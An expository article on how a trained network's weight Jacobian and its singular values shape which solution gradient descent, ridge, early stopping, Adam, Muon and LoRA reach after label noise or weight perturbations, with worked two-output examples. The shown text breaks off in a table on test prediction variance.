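# How the Jacobian of a trained neural network shapes what gradient descent does after a small perturbation

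## The Jacobian of a trained network and its singular values

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into one or more numerical outputs. Its weights are adjustable constants, and there may be billions of them. The Jacobian of the network with respect to its weights is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples come close to given targets. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes how the error would change with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

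Engineers rarely leave a trained network unchanged. They correct some of the labels and train a little longer, round the weights to save memory, remove units, or fine-tune on new data. Each of these changes disturbs a network that already fits its examples, and many weight settings will usually fit the disturbed problem equally well. The Jacobian at the starting point largely determines which of these settings gradient descent reaches and how far predictions on new inputs move. Its singular values, which measure how strongly the outputs respond to different combinations of weight changes, matter most.

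### Many weights, few constraints

The reference model is the trained network, and w* denotes its p weights. Let f(w) be the list of the network's outputs on all its training inputs, which contains n numbers. A network with ten outputs and 1,000 training images has n = 10,000. With targets y, the loss is ½‖f(w) − y‖², half the sum of the squared errors.

The theory is simplest when the reference model fits exactly, so that f(w*) = y. Real networks fall a little short, but an easy fix is to use the trained network's own outputs as the targets. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this kind, which is zero at the trained network by construction.

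An exact fit must satisfy n equations in p unknowns. When p is larger than n, each equation typically removes one dimension of freedom, leaving p − n. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that, for networks with smooth activation functions, the weight settings that fit exactly form a smooth surface of dimension p − n, if any exist. The result is generic, meaning that it may first require an arbitrarily small change to the targets. Cooper also proved that exact fits exist for a class of smooth activations once the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are data points.

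*Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) notes that networks on this surface give the same outputs on the training inputs but may differ on other inputs. They can also work quite differently inside. Huang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to hold three bits in memory, then walked each network's weights away from their trained values while preserving its outputs. The original network stored its memories as eight stable states. After an undirected walk, those states had disappeared and the internal activity drifted within eight separate regions, but accuracy stayed above 0.999.

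### The linear approximation

The entry of J in row i and column j is the derivative of training output i with respect to weight j, taken at w*. For a small weight change δ,

f(w* + δ) ≈ f(w*) + Jδ.

The linearized model replaces the network with the right-hand side for every δ. It is linear in the weights, but it can be as nonlinear in the input as the original network, because each row of J depends on its input in a complicated way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes row i as the feature vector of training example i. Under that description, the linearized model is ordinary linear regression on p features.

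The approximation leaves out everything that depends on products of weight changes. A deep network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, so changing both produces a cross term even if every activation function is linear. Nonlinear activation functions add further terms. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) separate the two effects exactly by writing the change in the outputs as the sum of Jδ, a polynomial of cross-layer terms computed with every activation's slope held fixed, and a remainder from changes in the slopes. In the image classifiers they trained on handwritten digits, the cross-layer terms made up most of the nonlinear part of the change throughout training. Under certain conditions, greater width tends to shrink the nonlinear part relative to Jδ.

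### Modes, strong and weak

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition. For J it reads

J = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ,

where r is the rank of J, the singular values s_i are positive numbers in decreasing order, the v_i are perpendicular directions of unit length in the space of weights, and the u_i are perpendicular directions of unit length in the space of training outputs. In words: moving the weights by one unit along v_i moves the training outputs by s_i along u_i, to first order, and does nothing along any other u. A mode is one singular value together with its two directions.

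A case with two training outputs and three weights is small enough to work by hand. Let J have rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0). The singular values are 3 and 0.1, and a unit step along each weight direction has these effects:

| Unit step along | Change in the two training outputs | Kind of direction |
|---|---|---|
| v_1 = (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | strong mode, s_1 = 3 |
| v_2 = (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | weak mode, s_2 = 0.1 |
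| v_3 = (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | null space |

The weight change needed along each mode is the desired output change divided by that mode's singular value. Raising the first output by 1 requires a move of 1/3 along v_1, while raising the second by 1 requires a move of 10 along v_2, thirty times as far. This ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one is the condition number, and a matrix with a large condition number is ill-conditioned. Any weight change (1/3, 10, c) raises both outputs by 1, whatever the value of c. The shortest such change has c = 0 and is called the minimum-norm solution.

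Each mode in this example moves only one training output. In a real network, u_i generally has nonzero entries for many outputs, so mode i moves them all together in fixed proportions.

The boundary between strong and weak modes is a choice. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, choose a cutoff and call the output directions above it the information space and those below it the nuisance space. The split is useful because the networks they examined had a few large singular values and many small ones. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trained model, where the squared singular values fall off roughly exponentially. Such a smooth decay has no gap at which to place the cutoff, so "strong" and "weak" are matters of degree.

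### The null space

The null space of J consists of the weight directions that change no training output to first order. Its dimension is p − r, which is at least p − n because the rank r cannot exceed n, but it can be far larger than p − n. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's baseline digit classifier has 67,210 weights, going by its layer sizes, and they analysed it on 10,000 images with ten outputs each. J therefore has 100,000 rows, more than it has columns, so the bound does not guarantee any null directions. Yet by the later stages of training, null directions confined to a single layer took up between 16% and 64% of the dimensions in the second and third hidden layers.

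The activation function explains most of the null space. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative, so a small change to its incoming weights has no effect on those examples. Only the examples that activate the unit constrain these weights. In the second hidden layer, this selectivity, together with unused input and output directions, accounted for nearly all of the null space. Networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, had no detectable exact null directions but a similarly large set of nearly null ones. In practice, the distinction between "null" and "very weak" often depends on a numerical threshold, as does any condition number computed for a large network.

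The null space is also local. Directions that are null at w* may not be null a little further on, and a long step along one can change the outputs through the terms that the linear approximation drops. Huang and colleagues therefore follow each step with a few steps of gradient descent to restore the original outputs, and recompute the flat directions when this no longer works well enough. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found null directions that keep the outputs nearly constant over much longer distances by choosing subspaces on which the cross-layer terms also vanish. In a width-64 ReLU network, the median distance was about 300 times that for generic directions.

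### The tangent kernel, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian

Much of the literature works with products of J with itself. They come out of a single step of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(f(w*) − y), as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, write it, so a step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηJᵀ(f(w*) − y). Multiply by J to get the first-order change in the outputs:

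−ηJJᵀ(f(w*) − y).

The n-by-n matrix JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j, and it measures how much a gradient step on one example moves the output on the other. In the two-output case JJᵀ is diagonal, with entries 9 and 0.01, so a step on one example doesn't move the output on the other. If each target is 1 above its output and η = 0.1, one step raises the first output by 0.9 and the second by 0.001.

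Multiplying in the other order gives the p-by-p Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀJ, which in the example is diagonal with entries 9, 0.01 and 0. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, the squares s_i², as *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) shows by the same decomposition. Squaring raises the condition number from 30 for J to 900 for either product, so figures from different papers are comparable only after checking which matrix they describe.

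The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes how the loss curves. For the squared loss it has two parts:

H = JᵀJ + Σ_i (f_i(w) − y_i) ∇²f_i(w),

with J taken at the same w. The sum weights the curvature of each output by the error on that output. At an exact fit all the errors are zero and H = JᵀJ. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, describe the two matrices as identical at a minimum, which for the squared loss is safe only if the minimum fits the targets exactly; a minimum with errors left over generally keeps some of the second part. When the errors are small the difference is negligible, according to *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024).

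This identity lets measurements of the Hessian stand in for measurements of J, which are harder to make on large networks. Huang and colleagues count a direction as flat if its Hessian eigenvalue is below some fraction of the largest, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment. For singular values, the corresponding fraction is roughly 0.0003 to 0.03. The weak mode of the example, at 0.033, is just above this range, so it would not count as flat. Changing the targets from y to y + ε makes the errors at w* nonzero. The Hessian of the new loss at w* is then JᵀJ − Σ_i ε_i ∇²f_i(w*), which equals JᵀJ only approximately, for small ε.

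The Hessian's eigenvalues depend on how the loss is scaled. Cooper's loss has no factor of ½, which doubles every eigenvalue. Some papers average the loss over examples instead of summing it as this notation does, which divides the eigenvalues by the number of examples.

### Other matrices with the same name

A paper about "the Jacobian" of a network may well be about a matrix other than J. The most common alternative is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the inputs, which measures how the outputs change when the input image changes and the weights stay fixed. *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (2018) studies the singular values of this input-output Jacobian in networks with random weights. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) also studies an input-output Jacobian, built as a product of layer matrices. Their results about singular values do not carry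 over to J.

*Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix of derivatives of each example's loss with respect to the weights, whereas J contains the derivatives of the network's output. For the squared loss, each row of the *Sven* matrix is the corresponding row of J multiplied by that example's error, so the matrix is zero at an exact fit even though J is not.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) studies the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. This "training Jacobian" is easily confused with the training-set Jacobian. In a network with 4,810 weights, about 3,000 of the training Jacobian's singular values were extremely close to one, so training left small displacements of the initial weights along the corresponding directions almost unchanged.

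### Kinds of perturbation

*TPV* (Arpit, 2026) treats several disturbances of a trained network in one framework, though they enter at different places. Label noise, which is random error in the training targets, changes y to y + ε once. The weights do not move until training resumes. In the linearized model, every gradient step is then a combination of the rows of J, so it has no component in the null space of J.

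Rounding the weights to fewer digits (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning) displaces the weights directly, by an amount that has no particular relation to the Jacobian. Arpit models rounding to a grid of spacing q as an independent error in each weight with variance q²/12. This error spreads over strong modes, weak modes and null directions alike. In the two-output example, displacing every weight by 0.1 changes the outputs by 0.3 and 0.01, and the change in the third weight has no effect on the training outputs.

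Other noise is renewed at every step. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep jittering as long as individual examples have nonzero errors. Adding fresh noise to the targets at each step keeps the weights moving even around an exact fit.

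## Theory: which solution gradient descent reaches

Suppose the reference model fits its targets exactly, the targets shift from y to y + ε, and training resumes from w*. In the linearized model a weight change δ gives the outputs y + Jδ. The loss is therefore ½‖Jδ − ε‖², and gradient descent repeats the step

δ_{t+1} = δ_t − ηJᵀ(Jδ_t − ε), starting from δ_0 = 0.

This regression problem has an exact solution, because the singular vectors of J split it into separate equations, one for each mode.

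### One equation per mode

Each step is Jᵀ times some vector, and Jᵀ turns every vector into a combination of the v_i. The weight change therefore always stays in the span of v_1, …, v_r. Let a_i be the displacement along v_i. Since Jv_i = s_i u_i, the component of the step along v_i is

a_i(t+1) = (1 − ηs_i²) a_i(t) + ηs_i (u_i·ε),

where u_i·ε is the component of the target shift along u_i. No other mode appears in the equation. The displacement stops changing at a_i = u_i·ε/s_i, where mode i has absorbed its whole share of the shift, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to that point by 1 − ηs_i². Starting from zero, the displacement after t steps is

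a_i(t) = (u_i·ε/s_i)(1 − (1 − ηs_i²)^t).

Gradient descent converges as long as η is below 2/s_1². A mode with a small singular value s_i converges slowly because it has to cover a distance proportional to 1/s_i, and its initial speed is proportional to s_i. The time needed therefore grows as 1/s_i².

Take the network with two outputs and three weights again, with J having rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), and raise both targets by 0.3. With η = 0.1, the formula gives:

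| | Strong mode, s_1 = 3 | Weak mode, s_2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the remaining error at each step | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Steps to fit 99% of the shift | 2 | about 4,600 |
| Displacement after 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Final displacement | 0.1 | 3 |

Full convergence moves the weights by (0.1, 3, 0). After 100 steps, the first output has reached its new target, but the second has risen by 0.029 out of the required 0.3. A larger learning rate barely helps because the strong mode diverges above η ≈ 0.22. Even at that limit, the weak mode would need about 2,000 steps.

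### The minimum-norm solution

As t grows, the weight change approaches δ, the sum of (u_i·ε/s_i)v_i over all modes. This is the minimum-norm solution. Any other weight change with the same effect on the training outputs differs from δ by a vector z in the null space. Since z is perpendicular to every v_i, adding it raises the squared length from ‖δ‖² to ‖δ‖² + ‖z‖². Zhao gives this proof for training that starts at the origin. Here training starts at w*, so the solution is the exact fit closest to the reference model, and its weights need not be small. In the example, every change of the form (0.1, 3, c) fits the new targets, and gradient descent reaches the one with c = 0.

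Gradient descent's preference for a short weight change comes entirely from the starting point and the directions that gradients can take. The loss has no term that favors short changes. Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias. Zhao points out that this bias does not by itself imply good predictions on new inputs.

If J has rank below n, some target shifts have a part outside the span of the u_i, which no weight change can produce in the linearized model. Gradient descent leaves that part as error and reaches the shortest of the weight changes that minimize the error. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's digit classifier has more training outputs than weights, so its J has rank below n.

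Arpit assumes that retraining finds the minimum-norm solution and derives a formula for how label noise changes predictions. In the linearized model, gradient descent from w* finds this solution if it runs to convergence.

### Displacing the weights instead of the targets

Now leave the targets alone and move the weights from w* to w* + d, as rounding or pruning would. The same equations apply with ε = 0 and a different starting point:

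a_i(t) = (1 − ηs_i²)^t (v_i·d).

Training shrinks the displacement along every v_i toward zero, fastest for the strong modes. It leaves the null-space part of d unchanged, because no gradient has a component there. If every weight in the example starts 0.1 too high, the displacement is about (0, 0.09, 0.1) after 100 steps at η = 0.1, and eventually (0, 0, 0.1). The training outputs recover completely, but the weights do not return to w*. They end at the exact fit closest to the displaced starting point, as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state for linear regression. The remaining displacement may still change predictions on new inputs.

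In a training run of limited length, very weak modes behave almost like null directions. After 100 steps, 90% of the displacement along the weak mode remains. More generally, the displacement along a mode hardly changes in t steps if ηts_i² is much smaller than 1. For 100 steps at η = 0.1, this means a singular value well below 0.3.

The formula also predicts the singular values of the training Jacobian, the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. They are |1 − ηs_i²|^t along each v_i and exactly one in the null space. The small network mentioned earlier had many singular values close to one, which fits this prediction, although J changed during that run and the linearized model only roughly approximates it.

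Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The gradient from the data doesn't counteract this in the null space, so the null-space part of the weights decays toward zero instead of being retained.

### Early stopping and ridge both damp weak modes

Most of the weight change in the example comes from the weak mode, and there are two common ways to limit it. One is to stop training early. The other is a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖δ‖² to the loss and so charges for distance from the reference model. The minimum of the penalized loss has displacement

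a_i = (u_i·ε/s_i) · s_i²/(s_i² + λ).

With λ = 0.01, the weak mode has s_2² = λ, so the penalty halves its final displacement from 3 to 1.5. The strong mode loses about a tenth of one percent. Early stopping multiplies the same final displacement u_i·ε/s_i by a different factor, 1 − (1 − ηs_i²)^t. For weak modes this is close to ηts_i², while the ridge factor is close to s_i²/λ, so the two roughly agree when λ = 1/(ηt). At η = 0.1 the fractions of the full displacement are:

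| | Strong mode | Weak mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 100 steps | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| Ridge with λ = 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.091 |
| Stop after 1,000 steps | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| Ridge with λ = 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.500 |

Early stopping matches ridge regression closely but not exactly. In strong modes, the error left by early stopping shrinks exponentially with training time, while the error under ridge shrinks only in proportion to λ. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses an exact equivalence between stopping a least-squares problem early and adding a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and decays over training. In the example, stopping after 100 steps is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.095 on the second weight and almost none on the first.

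The ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ goes to zero, and gradient descent approaches it as t goes to infinity, so both methods trace paths from w* to the same endpoint. These paths stay fairly close even outside least squares. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that on any smooth convex loss the two differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

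### Structured targets and random targets

Damping weak modes is useful if the part of ε that lies along them is mostly noise. One reason to expect this is that independent noise with variance σ² per target has the same expected squared component, σ², along every u_i. If a network has a few strong modes and thousands of weak ones, nearly all the noise falls on the weak ones. Fitting noise along weak modes also moves the parameters further, since the expected squared displacement along v_i is σ²/s_i². In the example, that is 0.11σ² for the strong mode and 100σ² for the weak one. Stopping after 100 steps reduces the 100σ² to about 0.9σ², but it also leaves 90% of any real correction along that mode unlearned.

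Real labels aren't spread evenly across the Jacobian's modes. Oymak and colleagues measured this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using 9,999 photographs of cars, aeroplanes and birds. With three outputs per image, the labels form a vector of about 30,000 numbers. They took the 50 strongest modes as the information space and the rest as the nuisance space. A random vector would have about 0.17% of its squared length in the information space. The correct labels had 52% there before training and 97% after. With half the labels replaced by wrong ones, the figures were 34% and 56%.

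Part of this alignment is trivial, because one third of the squared length of a balanced three-class label vector comes from the class average, which is the same for every image and doesn't change however many labels are corrupted. If the strong modes can move all the outputs for one class together, which seems likely, that average would account for nearly all of the 34%. The gap in alignment between correct and corrupted labels and the increase during training are both better evidence than either number alone. The increase also means that the trained network's Jacobian suits its task better than the Jacobian at its random initialization.

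As the theory predicted, error fell quickly in the information space and slowly in the nuisance space. With half the labels corrupted, test error was lowest at around epoch 100 of 800 and then rose steadily as the network fitted the wrong labels. The increase came from the nuisance space, while test error in the information space stayed level.

Oymak and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to pretrained starting weights. It covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, in which only the input weights train. A chosen cutoff α separates strong modes from weak ones, and training runs for Γ/(ηα²) steps, where Γ ≥ 1 sets the length of the run. In the linearized model, every mode above the cutoff then has at most a fraction e^(−Γ) of its error left. The bound on classification error grows with the part of the initial error that lies in the nuisance space. When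 training resumes from an exact fit, that initial error is ε, so the bound is useful for a structured correction and poor for random noise. The required width grows as the inverse eighth power of the cutoff, so halving the cutoff to include weaker modes multiplies the width by 256.

Wu and colleagues later compared early stopping with ridge in linear regression, where a linear rule plus noise generates the targets. They proved that when gradient descent stops at a time inversely proportional to the ridge penalty, its excess error on new data is at most a constant times that of ridge. On some problems, even with the best possible penalty, ridge has a larger excess error by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. They attribute a similar advantage of stochastic gradient descent over ridge to the faster decay of its error in strong directions, the same difference shown in the table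 above.

*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that the best explicit penalty can be nearly optimal in settings where the best early stopping is not. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a constant factor still allows ridge to do modestly better. The same paper cites a proof by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) that, for certain dense signals, well-timed early stopping has at most 1.69 times the error of ridge. So for a problem with many weak modes, using one of the two methods matters much more than which one is used.

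### A guarantee for nonlinear networks

The derivation so far is exact only for the linearized model. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved a version for the network itself that doesn't require random initialization, so it applies to training from w*. It requires two conditions to hold everywhere in a ball around the starting weights.

- All n singular values of the Jacobian lie between α and β, with α > 0.
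- The Jacobian varies slowly. Either it differs between any two points of the ball by at most α²/(2β), measured by its largest singular value, or its rate of change has a bound L.

The ball must have radius 4/α times the initial error. At w* the outputs equal the old targets, so the initial error is ‖ε‖ and the radius is 4‖ε‖/α. If the learning rate is at most 1/(2β²), or smaller still when the second condition relies on L and L is large, gradient descent fits the new targets. The squared error shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηα²/2 at each step. At every step the weights also satisfy

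(α/4)‖w_t − w*‖ + ‖f(w_t) − y − ε‖ ≤ ‖ε‖,

so they never leave the ball. The whole path, not just the net displacement, is at most 4‖ε‖/α long.

Within the ball, moving the parameters a distance d changes the outputs by at most βd, so every exact fit is at least ‖ε‖/β from the start. Gradient descent travels at most 4‖ε‖/α, so it ends at most 4β/α times as far from the start as the nearest solution is. With a smaller learning rate, the factor improves to β/α and the ball's radius shrinks to ‖ε‖/α.

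In the running example, α = 0.1, β = 3 and ‖ε‖ is about 0.42, so the ball has radius 17, although the weights move only 3. If the example were the linear approximation of a real network, the first form of the slow-variation condition would require the Jacobian to change by at most 0.0017 across that ball, one sixtieth of its smallest singular value. The guarantee would then be that the final weights are no farther from the starting point than 120 times the distance to the nearest solution. In the linearized model, they reach the nearest solution exactly.

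The theorem is much weaker still for large networks. If β/α is 3,000, it allows the final weights to be 12,000 times as far from the initial weights as the nearest solution is, and it requires the Jacobian to change by no more than 1/6,000 of its smallest singular value. If α = 0, the ball is infinitely large and the theorem guarantees nothing. α is 0 whenever the rank of J is below n, for example if the training set contains the same image twice or if there are more training outputs than weights. The condition number as defined here ignores zero singular values, so it can be finite even when α = 0.

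The bound is this pessimistic largely because it must hold for the worst possible ε, a shift that lies entirely along the weakest mode. In the example, raising only the first target by 0.3 moves the weights by 0.1, but the theorem still requires a ball of radius 12. The linearized model can fit the shifted targets even when α = 0, provided ε lies in the span of the u_i. Oymak and colleagues later avoided part of the problem by replacing the smallest singular value with a cutoff.

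More training data makes the conditions harder to meet. Extra rows in the Jacobian can only lower α and raise β, and the initial error typically grows with the square root of n. When Oymak and Soltanolkotabi apply the theorem to networks with one hidden layer, they need at least as many input features as training examples. They call the gap between such requirements and practice huge.

They have a cleaner result for a single unit with a strictly increasing activation function and no more examples than weights. Here gradient descent converges to the exact fit nearest its starting weights, as in linear regression, because every gradient is a combination of the same input vectors throughout training. The minimum-norm result therefore depends on the gradients staying in a fixed span, which doesn't require a linear model. In a deeper network, the span changes as the weights change.

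The theorem also extends to stochastic gradient descent with one random example per step. For a chosen ν ≥ 3, the weights stay in a ball of radius ν‖ε‖/α with probability at least 1 − (4/ν)(β/α)^(1/p). With many weights, (β/α)^(1/p) is close to one, so ν = 40 gives a probability of about 90%. Proofs for other optimizers rely on a similar condition. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) proves that Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, converges in regression by showing that the smallest eigenvalue of a Gram matrix stays above zero throughout training. The proof does not establish which solution Adam reaches.

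### Other optimizers select other solutions

Momentum and random batches keep every step in the span of the v_i. In linear regression they therefore reach the same minimum-norm solution as plain gradient descent, as Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) note in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* An optimizer that rescales the gradient can leave the span. The simplest case is a fixed preconditioner, a positive definite matrix P that multiplies every gradient. If J has rank n, the limit is

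δ = PJᵀ(JPJᵀ)⁻¹ε,

and Amari and colleagues show that among all exact fits it minimizes δᵀP⁻¹δ instead of ‖δ‖². Movement is cheap in directions where P takes long steps.

The effect appears only when an output depends on more than one weight. If a single output has J = (1, 2) and its target rises by 1, every weight change (a, b) with a + 2b = 1 fits the new target.

| Method | Weight change | Quantity it minimizes |
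|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | a² + b² |
| Preconditioned with P = diag(4, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | a²/4 + b² |
| Adam without its stability constant | (1/3, 1/3) | the larger of \|a\| and \|b\| |
| Gradient descent on √a and √b, from near zero | (0, 0.5) | a + b, with both nonnegative |

Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient. In this problem the gradient is always proportional to (1, 2), so the division makes both weights move equally, along a line whose only exact fit is (1/3, 1/3). Equal steps have a component along the null direction (2, −1), so Adam changes the null-space part of the weights. With several outputs, the gradient changes direction during training, and there is no such simple rule. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor for numerical stability. Once the gradients are far smaller than this constant, the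 steps become proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

Some preconditioners leave the endpoint unchanged. Amari and colleagues consider P = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹, up to scaling, which engineers use to speed up training on badly conditioned problems. It multiplies each v_i by 1/(s_i² + λ), which keeps the steps in the same span, so the endpoint is still the minimum-norm solution. But if λ is small, weak modes converge almost as fast as strong ones, and early stopping no longer damps them selectively. Estimating the preconditioner from the whole data distribution instead of the training set changes the endpoint. Amari and colleagues proved that this version has the lowest error from label noise in the class they studied, while plain gradient descent can do better when the labels are clean.

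Adam seems to keep some of the ordering by strength. When Oymak and colleagues trained their image classifier with Adam, error in the information space fell below 0.04% of the initial squared error within 100 epochs, compared with 1% for stochastic gradient descent.

Theorems about which solution Adam reaches mostly concern classification, where the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. The margin measures how far the examples are from the decision boundary relative to the size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that different optimizers are biased toward large margins under different measures of size. Gradient descent with momentum uses Euclidean length, and Adam without the stability constant uses the largest weight in absolute value, as in the table. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds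 that when noise keeps the weights moving near a set of exact fits, Adam drifts toward a small sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, while stochastic gradient descent drifts toward a small sum of the entries themselves.

Muon, a recent optimizer for training language models, treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. It keeps the singular vectors of the layer's gradient matrix and sets all the nonzero singular values to one. These are singular values of the gradient, not of J. Suppose four weights form a 2-by-2 matrix and the derivative of a single output with respect to it is diag(1, 2). To raise the output by 1, gradient descent changes the matrix by diag(0.2, 0.4), while idealized Muon changes it by diag(1/3, 1/3). The largest singular value of Muon's change is 1/3, the smallest possible for any change that raises the output by 1.

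Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) extend the analysis in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* to regression with a matrix of outputs. They study an idealized process that repeatedly applies Muon-like steps to the weights while keeping the fit exact. Under a condition on the data, the singular values of the weight matrix move toward equality. In their experiments, gradient descent with steps of the same size did not reproduce Muon's behaviour, so the effect is more than a change of speed. Muon did better than AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, on a small language model but worse on a small image model.

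Whether Muon's preference helps under label noise depends on the data. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) study this in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, using a linear classifier, idealized Muon and partly wrong labels. Each input is a matrix containing a shared signal plus a component unique to that input, which lets the classifier memorize its label. When all the unique components shared one singular direction, Muon classified new inputs almost perfectly and gradient descent was close to chance. When they spread these components over many directions and changed nothing else, gradient descent did much better than Muon. They also proved that a single Muon step can fit every wrong label and still classify new inputs well, while further training makes its predictions worse. Early stopping can therefore help here even after the noise is fitted, whereas in the linearized model it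 helps by leaving the noise unfitted.

In practice, Muon uses a short iteration that only approximately equalizes the singular values. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) studies when this approximation removes Muon's characteristic bias and when the bias returns. Practitioners also combine Muon with weight decay. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that this combination implicitly limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The limit applies to the weights themselves, so it does not favour solutions near w*.

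Low-rank fine-tuning changes which solution gradient descent reaches by restricting where the weights can go. The usual method, LoRA, freezes a layer's weight matrix and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, a small step changes the layer by −η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG). B starts at zero, so at first only the GAᵀA term contributes. The factor AᵀA acts as a preconditioner that blocks every direction outside the span of A's few rows. The minimum-norm solution usually lies partly outside that span, so LoRA either reaches a different fit or leaves some error. As B grows, the preconditioner changes, and the formula for a fixed P no longer applies.

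The last row of the table comes from Zhao, who shows that rewriting the weights can have as much effect as replacing the optimizer. Gradient descent on the square roots of the weights moves small weights very slowly, so it favours solutions with many zeros. Networks with several layers contain products of weights and can behave in the same way. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that computes a linear rule, with each coefficient built from products of an input weight and an output weight. The network trains on one task, has its output weights reset, and then trains on another. Anguita and colleagues derived the exact cost that the second stage minimizes. For coefficient changes z that are small relative to a scale √k, this cost is close to z²/(2√k), and for large changes it grows only slightly faster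 than |z|.

The scale √k is larger for coefficients that pretraining made large, so these are easier to change. In the small-change regime, this is the minimum-norm rule of the linearized model. Larger weights give larger derivatives, so a given change in the coefficient requires a smaller change in the weights. Outside that regime, the derivatives change substantially during fine-tuning, and gradient descent tends to reach solutions that change a few coefficients a lot. The Jacobian at the start of fine-tuning is then not enough to identify the solution.

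## Theory: how far predictions on new inputs move

Retraining on shifted targets changes the weights by δ, the sum of (u_i·ε/s_i)v_i over all modes. The outputs on the training inputs move to the new targets wherever the model can reach them, so their change is known in advance. The change on other inputs depends on the Jacobian. Test prediction variance (TPV) is the average squared change in a trained model's outputs under small random changes to its weights. Here the weight changes mostly come from retraining on noisy labels. "TPV" alone means the average over new inputs, and "training-set TPV" means the average over the training inputs.

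### A formula for label noise

Take a network with one output and a new input x. Let g(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, at w*. To first order, the prediction changes by g(x)·δ. Writing b_i(x) = v_i·g(x) for the component of the gradient along v_i, this is

g(x)·δ = Σ_i b_i(x)(u_i·ε)/s_i.

The null-space part of g(x) drops out because δ has no component there.

Under label noise with mean zero, the numbers u_i·ε are uncorrelated and each has variance σ². Squaring the sum and averaging over the noise therefore removes all the cross terms and leaves σ² Σ_i b_i(x)²/s_i². Averaging over new inputs as well gives Arpit's central formula:

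TPV ≈ σ² Σ_i B_ii/s_i²,

where B_ii is the mean of b_i(x)² over new inputs. This number is the alignment of new inputs with mode i. Noise along a weak mode causes a large weight change, but the change does harm only if predictions on new inputs depend on that weight direction.

The formula is exact in the linearized model if training converges and the reference model fits the clean targets. The retrained model need not fit the noisy targets. Because the noise has mean zero, the expected squared error on new inputs is the reference model's squared error plus TPV.

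Real labelling mistakes are harder to analyse because the noise doesn't have mean zero. For example, replacing 10% of class labels with random ones shifts the average target toward the other classes. The cross terms then don't average to zero, so we have to square the full sum over modes.

If an input's gradient is perpendicular to every training gradient, b_i(x) = 0 for all i, so label noise doesn't move its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. A shift in the network's outputs affects such inputs very differently. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TULiP*, imagine shifting the outputs by up to α on every input before training ends, then continuing to train on the original targets. Training repairs the shift on the training inputs. In the linearized model, they bound the change left at a new input by a constant plus a multiple of the distance from g(x) to the nearest training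 gradient. The multiple grows exponentially with the remaining training time, so the bound can be very loose, but it fits the intuition that the shift persists on unfamiliar inputs. They use this idea to detect inputs unlike the training data. Low TPV under label noise would be a poor way to detect them, because label noise may not move their predictions.

### Conditioning and alignment together

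In the running example, J has singular values 3 and 0.1 and n = 2. Its condition number is 30 in every row of this table, yet TPV varies by a factor of about 900:

| Alignment of new inputs | Strong mode, B_11/s_1² | Weak mode, B_22/s_2² | TPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_ii = 1 in both modes | 0.11 | 100 | about 100σ² |
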